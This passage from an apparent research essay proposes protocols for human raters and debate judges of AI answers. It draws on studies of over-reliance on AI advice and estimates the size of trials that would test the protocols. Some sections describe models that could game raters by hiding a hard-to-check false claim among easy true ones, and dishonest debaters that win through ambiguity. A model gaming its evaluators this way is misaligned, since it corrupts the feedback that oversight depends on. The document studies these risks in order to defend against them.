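The closest thing to a direct trial is Yan (2026), *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, which randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to three groups. In the main task, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each of 12 classroom scenarios. One group answered, saw an AI's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. Another saw the recommendation before answering, and the third had no AI. Half of the recommendations contained a deliberate error in otherwise professional advice. The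 table shows the final answers.

| | Own answer first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and reason both right, after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Plan and reason both right, after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Plan and reason both copied from misleading advice | 25.8% | 46.8% |

By these figures, answering first raises overall accuracy whenever the AI is wrong more than about 6% of the time. That threshold is very rough, because the true effect after good advice could be a much larger loss than the one point measured, or a small gain. The groups also differed in more than order, since only the first had to answer unaided and only the second was prompted to reread the scenario. And the students chose from four options, which is a somewhat different task from rating a model's answer.

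Agudo and colleagues found a limit to this protection. In their first experiment, 66% of people who judged a defendant before seeing the AI's wrong assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. But after the people who judged first saw the assessment, only 43% of them were right. Of the 74 people in this group, 10 ended up agreeing with the AI and 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, so the wrong advice seems to have created doubt more often than agreement. Keeping the first verdicts on record would have preserved the accurate ones.

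### A protocol for rating answers

The following protocol is inferred from these studies and from forensic practice. It is meant for factual questions, where a rater can check at least some of a model's claims.

1. The rater reads the question and the sources, and writes down what a good answer has to get right.
2. The rater records a provisional answer and labels it as certain, unsure or a guess.
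3. The software shows the outputs in random positions and without the models' names, at first only as lists of factual claims. The rater checks these against the sources and records a verdict on accuracy.
4. The rater reads the full outputs, including the arguments, and scores presentation separately. To change the accuracy verdict, the rater has to cite the evidence that changed it.
5. The rater sees any AI help, starting with quotations and search results and ending with the AI's verdict. The same rule applies to changes.
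6. A second rater repeats all of this without seeing any of the first rater's work. If the two disagree, a third person examines the evidence they cited.

The order follows LSU-E in putting relevant, objective and less biasing information first. The first step includes the sources because annotators in the privacy study, who saw the two messages but not the emails and files that the agent had read, judged omissions largely by what the other message contained. Their agreement was 0.12 on omissions and 0.56 on leaks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tamber and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the rarity of omissions, but raters who never see the sources will still miss whatever both messages leave out.

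The software keeps every verdict, along with the reason and the time. Raters should give their reasons immediately, because a rater who has to justify a choice later might defend the opposite one. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses, and the researchers secretly swapped four of each person's choices. Thirty-nine people noticed none of the swaps.

A developer also has to decide which verdict to train the model on. The accuracy verdict from step 3 should stand unless the rater later cites a fact they had overlooked. If the rater labelled that verdict certain, someone who has not seen the AI's advice should also have to agree to the change. This rule would waste some good advice, since people already tend to reject correct advice that contradicts their first judgment. That loss seems acceptable when the purpose is to find a model's mistakes.

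Hiding the first rater's work may matter more than hiding the AI's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion on a mammogram was wrong, second readers' odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from an AI rather than a colleague. If raters behave the same way, they will be more likely to repeat a colleague's mistake than an AI's.

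### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks which mountain's summit is farthest from the centre of the Earth. One output names Everest in four confident paragraphs, and another names Chimborazo, in Ecuador, in two sentences. The rater has reference tables of mountain heights and of the Earth's radius at different latitudes.

The rater writes that a good answer must measure from the Earth's centre instead of from sea level, then records "Everest" as a guess. The software lists the claims in each output. The claims in one are that Everest is 8,849 metres high, that it is the highest mountain above sea level, and that its summit is farthest from the Earth's centre. The claims in the other are that Chimborazo is 6,263 metres high, that the Earth bulges at the equator, and that Chimborazo's summit is farthest from the centre.

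All the claims are true except one of the conclusions, so checking them one by one doesn't settle the question. But the rater can use the table of radii, as the criterion indicates. At Everest's latitude, sea level is about 6,373 kilometres from the Earth's centre, and adding 9 for the mountain puts the summit at 6,382. Sea level at Chimborazo is 6,378 kilometres from the centre, and adding 6 gives 6,384. The rater records Chimborazo as certain and includes the sums.

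The rater then reads the full outputs and gives the Everest answer a higher score for presentation. An AI assistant quotes a source on Everest's height and concludes that the answer is Everest. Since the quotation contains nothing about distance from the Earth's centre, the rater keeps the original verdict. The second rater, working separately, overlooks the table of radii and marks the question as undecided. A third person sees the first rater's calculations, redoes them and confirms that the answer is Chimborazo.

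In the usual order, a rater with the same hunch would have read the long answer first, looked up Everest's height, found that the answer had it right and perhaps grown more confident. The protection here came from the written criterion, since the provisional answer was wrong. A rater who had written "must name the highest mountain" would have checked the wrong thing and confidently recorded a mistaken verdict, so developers should test raters' criteria as well as their verdicts.

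### A protocol for judging debates

A debate judge needs a different rule about first judgments. Carro and colleagues' judges became more accurate after a debate, so a developer that kept only the first vote would throw away that benefit. The judge's starting view is useful mainly for measuring how far the debate moved it. This protocol is also an inference:

1. The judge reads the question and any available sources, records a provisional answer and notes what evidence would settle the matter.
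2. Both sides write their opening statements at the same time, beginning with their evidence. Half of the judges see one side's statement first, and half see the other's.
3. Each side replies once. The judge can ask either side to define a term or show where its evidence comes from.
4. The judge votes, with a confidence level and a reason, and the software locks the vote.
5. Only then can the judge see other votes, discuss the case or read an AI's verdict. The developer trains on the locked votes and keeps any later changes for study.

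The judge should not learn which answer the model would have chosen on its own. Recchia and colleagues describe this as the ideal condition, because a judge who knows the model's choice may favour arguments that support it. Assigning the sides at random and hiding the assignment would help, but not if the judge can guess which answer a capable model would choose.

If the debaters speak in turn, changing the display order is not enough, because the second speaker can tailor its case to the first speaker's. The developer should run each debate twice, with a different side speaking first each time, and show each version to different judges. The developer could then also measure the effect of speaking order, which the Brown University study could not separate from differences between its stories.

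The questions in step 3 are a partial defence against vagueness. According to AISI, dishonest debaters in early experiments at OpenAI could win by using ambiguous language. The researchers proposed cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a debater as it was at an earlier point in the debate, so that the debater can't adjust the meaning of an earlier statement to suit a later argument. A developer can do this by restoring a saved copy of a model, which isn't possible with a human debater. AISI says that more recent debate experiments with people have not used cross-examination.

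### When the persuasion is part of the answer

The most obvious objection is that a rater eventually has to read the whole answer, including anything persuasive in it. The persuasive material therefore can't be withheld permanently, but it can be delayed. Dror points out that linear sequential unmasking handles biasing information that an examiner needs in the same way.

Delaying the argument gives the developer a verdict that the argument could not have influenced. The developer can also compare raters' accuracy before and after they read the argument. Suppose that, on test questions with known answers, raters are right 70% of the time after checking the claims and 60% after reading the full outputs. The developer then knows that the arguments are misleading raters, even if it can't tell whether length, tone or something else is responsible.

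Information withheld until after a rater's first verdict can still sway the rater once it is revealed, as Agudo and colleagues' experiment showed. In Yan's experiment, people recorded their answers, then saw misleading advice and changed about 10% of those answers from right to wrong. A developer that used only the final verdicts would lose part of the protection that the delay provides.

Some outputs also can't be separated into claims and arguments. The tone of a condolence letter is a large part of its quality, and a proof consists of its argument. For such outputs, a developer could still hide the models' names and have raters write their criteria first, but the rest of the protocol would add little.

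Even for factual answers, a person or a model has to list the claims. A model may omit a false statement or drop an important qualification, so raters should compare the list with the full output in step 4 and add whatever is missing.

### When the model adapts to the protocol

Sequential unmasking assumes that the evidence does not adapt to the way it is examined. But if a developer rewards answers in which raters find no errors, training may favour answers with many true, easily checked claims and one false claim that takes an hour to investigate.

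A developer can make checking less predictable by choosing at random which claims each rater must investigate. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, one of which is false, and a rater thoroughly checks five. If raters choose the easiest five, they may never reach the false one. If the software picks five at random, one rater has a 25% chance of reaching it, and the chance that at least one of two raters with separate random selections reaches it is 44%. This only works if the raters can recognise the false claim when they check it.

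A fixed protocol could still become less effective as training continues. The developer would have to repeat the test with known answers on each new version of the model and check whether raters accept a larger share of its wrong answers. This need for retesting is the biggest weakness in the comparison with forensics, where a laboratory can validate a method once and expect the result to hold for similar prints.

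### Questions the rater cannot answer

A provisional answer is of little use if it is a guess, as most were in Recchia and colleagues' main study.

One alternative is to break a hard question into subtasks that a rater can answer. Filling in the subtasks with a model's answers was harmful in Shi and colleagues' study, but Xu and colleagues suggest that the risk is lower when raters complete them without seeing the model's answers. In Xu and colleagues' study, candidate answers helped raters mainly when the model was right, but subtasks didn't show this imbalance. This is some reason to leave the subtasks blank, although a model that writes them can still steer raters by what it leaves out.

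When this fails too, the rater should answer "cannot tell". The developer can then pay an expert, hold a debate or leave the question out of training. Leaving it out has a hidden drawback, because the reward model will still score answers to similar questions using whatever it learned from easier ones. Its scores on the hardest material would then not be based on any human judgment of that material.

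### The cost in time and effort

The best available figures on time come from a study of doctors by Everett and colleagues. Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the analysis first, but the difference could be due to chance. The gap grew to 92 seconds, or 15%, after the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions for every case, for instance by pasting in the case without their own answers.

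All six were among the 43 doctors who were supposed to answer first. People under time pressure will probably skip a step whose benefit they can't see, so the software should not show an output until the rater has recorded a judgment. The website in the privacy study already had similar controls, requiring explanations of at least 12 words and warning annotators who tried to finish an item in under 90 seconds.

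Payment might also help. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment with 180 people in which a new incentive scheme significantly reduced over-reliance on AI advice. Jain and colleagues had offered a bonus for accuracy, but their raters still deferred. The design of a reward may therefore matter more than its size, although the tasks also differed.

The full protocol would take longer than answering first, since it also involves checking claims and hiring a second rater. But a developer would not have to use it for every item. If it took three times as long as an ordinary rating, using it on a random 10% of items would increase total rating time by 20%. The developer could have other people rate the same items in the ordinary way and compare the two sets of ratings. A consistent difference would reveal a bias in the ordinary ratings, and the developer could then correct those ratings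 or stop using them.

The protocol should be used on some randomly chosen items, not just those that look difficult, because a persuasive wrong answer can make a difficult question look easy, as the Everest answer might. AISI cites research suggesting that people should decide quickly on both very easy and very hard questions and spend their time on those in between, but a persuasive answer can lead raters to misjudge which questions those are.

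### How large a trial would have to be

In Shi and colleagues' study, seeing candidate answers lowered the accuracy of committees of three on model-wrong items from about 37% to 21%. A trial could test whether the protocol prevents this loss. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates and p̄ is their average, the number of model-wrong items needed in each group is approximately:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

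The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. For 37% and 21%, the answer is about 125. The model would get most items in a trial right, so the total has to be much larger.

| Accuracy on model-wrong items, with and without the protocol | Model-wrong items per group | Total per group if the model errs 25% of the time | Total per group if it errs 10% of the time |
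|---|---|---|---|
| 37%, 21% (prevents all of the loss) | 125 | 500 | 1,250 |
| 29%, 21% (prevents half of the loss) | 460 | 1,840 | 4,600 |

The second row is the more realistic target, since wrong advice still influenced people who had answered before seeing it. Better models make fewer errors, so researchers have to collect more ratings to find the same number of them, which makes the trial more expensive.

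These figures depend on the verdicts being independent, which they may not be if raters share the working conditions that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn about. If each committee judged five model-wrong items and its verdicts correlated at 0.1, the trial would need 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 times as many verdicts, or 175 per group instead of 125.

The number of different questions matters too. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 people so that they would have a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about eight percentage points in overall accuracy. Each group made over 600 judgments of wrong answers, but on the same 12 questions. A result from so few questions might not hold for other questions.

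Researchers could save money by using questions that the model is known to get wrong. But raters who see errors in half of their items, as Yan's participants did, may become more suspicious than they would be at work. AISI notes the opposite problem in real auditing, where almost everything is fine and people struggle to stay alert for the rare failure. An error rate close to the real one would require a larger trial but make the result more useful.

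The comparison group should also write criteria and spend about as long on each item, but see the AI's answer from the start. Otherwise, extra effort could explain any benefit. A third group without AI would show how much of the loss in accuracy the protocol prevents. Researchers should decide beforehand which verdict counts. They should also measure how often raters reject right answers, because a protocol that only made people more sceptical would still improve results on items where the AI is wrong.

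The smallest trial at a 10% error rate would need 7,500 ratings, with three raters for each item in two groups of 1,250. At ten minutes per rating and the £10 an hour that Tamber and colleagues paid, wages would come to about £12,500. Experts would cost more, and a third group would raise the cost by half. Lambert estimates that collecting preference data well costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so a developer that already buys such data could afford the trial.
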